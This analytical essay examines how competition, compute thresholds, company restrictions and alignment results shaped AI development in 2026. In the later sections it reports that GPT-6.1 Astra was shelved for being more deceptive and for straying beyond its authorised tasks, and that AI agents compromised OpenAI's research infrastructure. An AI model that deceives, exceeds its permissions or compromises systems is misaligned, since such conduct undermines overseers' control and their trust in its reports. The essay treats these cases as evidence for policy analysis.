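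American leaders have stated the connection more openly. In early November 2026, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

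Rivalry with China therefore seems to weaken American rules on domestic developers and strengthen those on chips. Feng describes concern in Washington about China's progress four months before the chip rule. This is consistent with rivalry having strengthened the chip rules, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it. A map with one regulation factor has only one cell for the effect of competitive pressure on regulation, so it can't show both effects. A panel has good reason to split the factor here, because it can name the cell where the two parts differ.

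Even for chips, competition works in both directions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. For the year and a half in between, the rule was still on the books but had no effect. A panel that scored regulation by counting rules would have scored it too high. The example's definition, which includes enforcement, would have led to a more accurate score.

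### Rules that better algorithms outgrow

Regulation can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers comments by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, it called that figure a starting point. McCandlish now warns that the threshold would miss some capable models, and says that relying on it alone had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

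If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress. After that, models as capable as those trained today with 10²⁶ operations would again fall below the threshold. A typical map has an arrow from regulation to compute but none showing that better algorithms make the rule less effective.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees the same trend as bad news for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters to check that nobody is breaking the terms. In a reply, another commenter notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest may still use more than 10²⁶ operations. Monitoring could still catch the most advanced training runs for now, even if it misses the ones that follow a year later.

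### A restriction that moved compute elsewhere

The November chip rule has already changed how some companies behave. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have approached American clients to replace lost demand from China. It also reports that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 at a later date. The fall is consistent with lower Chinese demand, but new supply could also have caused it.

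The most precise record of a restriction at work comes from a company's own rules. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, as its internal safety framework defines them. It then required staff to run the model only in more secure research environments. The September report shows what happened to the chips used for reinforcement learning over the following week:

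- The amount allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.
- The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models were already using nearly three times as much compute as the Astra class, and that the total fell by only about 2%. An arrow from the restriction to Astra's compute should be very strong, while an arrow to OpenAI's total compute should be almost zero. A panel could draw either arrow, depending on how it defines compute.

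The restriction may still have succeeded, since its purpose was to keep a possibly dangerous model secure, but it would have been a poor way to slow AI research as a whole. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute after a restriction frees it. A comparison over one week inside one company is narrow evidence, and some of the shift might have happened anyway, but most influence maps rest on less direct evidence.

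### The model that failed its alignment tests

Alignment progress has the lowest influence score in the six-factor example, with only weak links to regulation and capability. A panel that saw alignment as a result of other factors would probably agree with that score. But an alignment result stopped one of the industry's most closely watched products in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

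The decision and the stated reason are on record, but it is less certain that the tests were decisive. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so skipping a version delayed OpenAI by only a few weeks. A company with a better model nearly ready loses little by holding back a flawed one, and it might decide differently if the wait were a year.

The event doesn't show that alignment has a strong effect on capability as the panel defined it. GPT-6.1 Astra could do the same things inside OpenAI after the decision as before, and only who could use it changed. The example has no factor for release, although release brings in revenue and alarms rivals. If the panel added one, alignment progress would have a strong positive arrow to it, which might surprise people who fund safety research. Better alignment methods would let models like this one pass and reach the market sooner, adding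 to competitive pressure.

The strength of the link also seems to have changed during the year. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It then raised its alignment standards and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The higher standards probably contributed to the decision in September, though OpenAI's September report came out too early to confirm this. A panel that gave the link a low score in June may have been right at the time.

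One cancelled release is weak evidence of how often companies hold back models because of alignment results, since releases that go ahead despite poor results attract less attention. A full list of models with their test results, including those that narrowly passed, would be better evidence. Companies would also need to publish the pass mark before testing, so that outsiders could see whether anyone changed it.

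OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed generalizing the link between alignment and the pace of development. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Alignment progress would then determine how fast capability could grow, a far stronger role than most maps give it.

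Substitution could weaken this plan, as it weakened the Astra restriction. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, where o3 has a similar score of 147, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of progress, and a limit on pretraining loss would have missed all of it. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.
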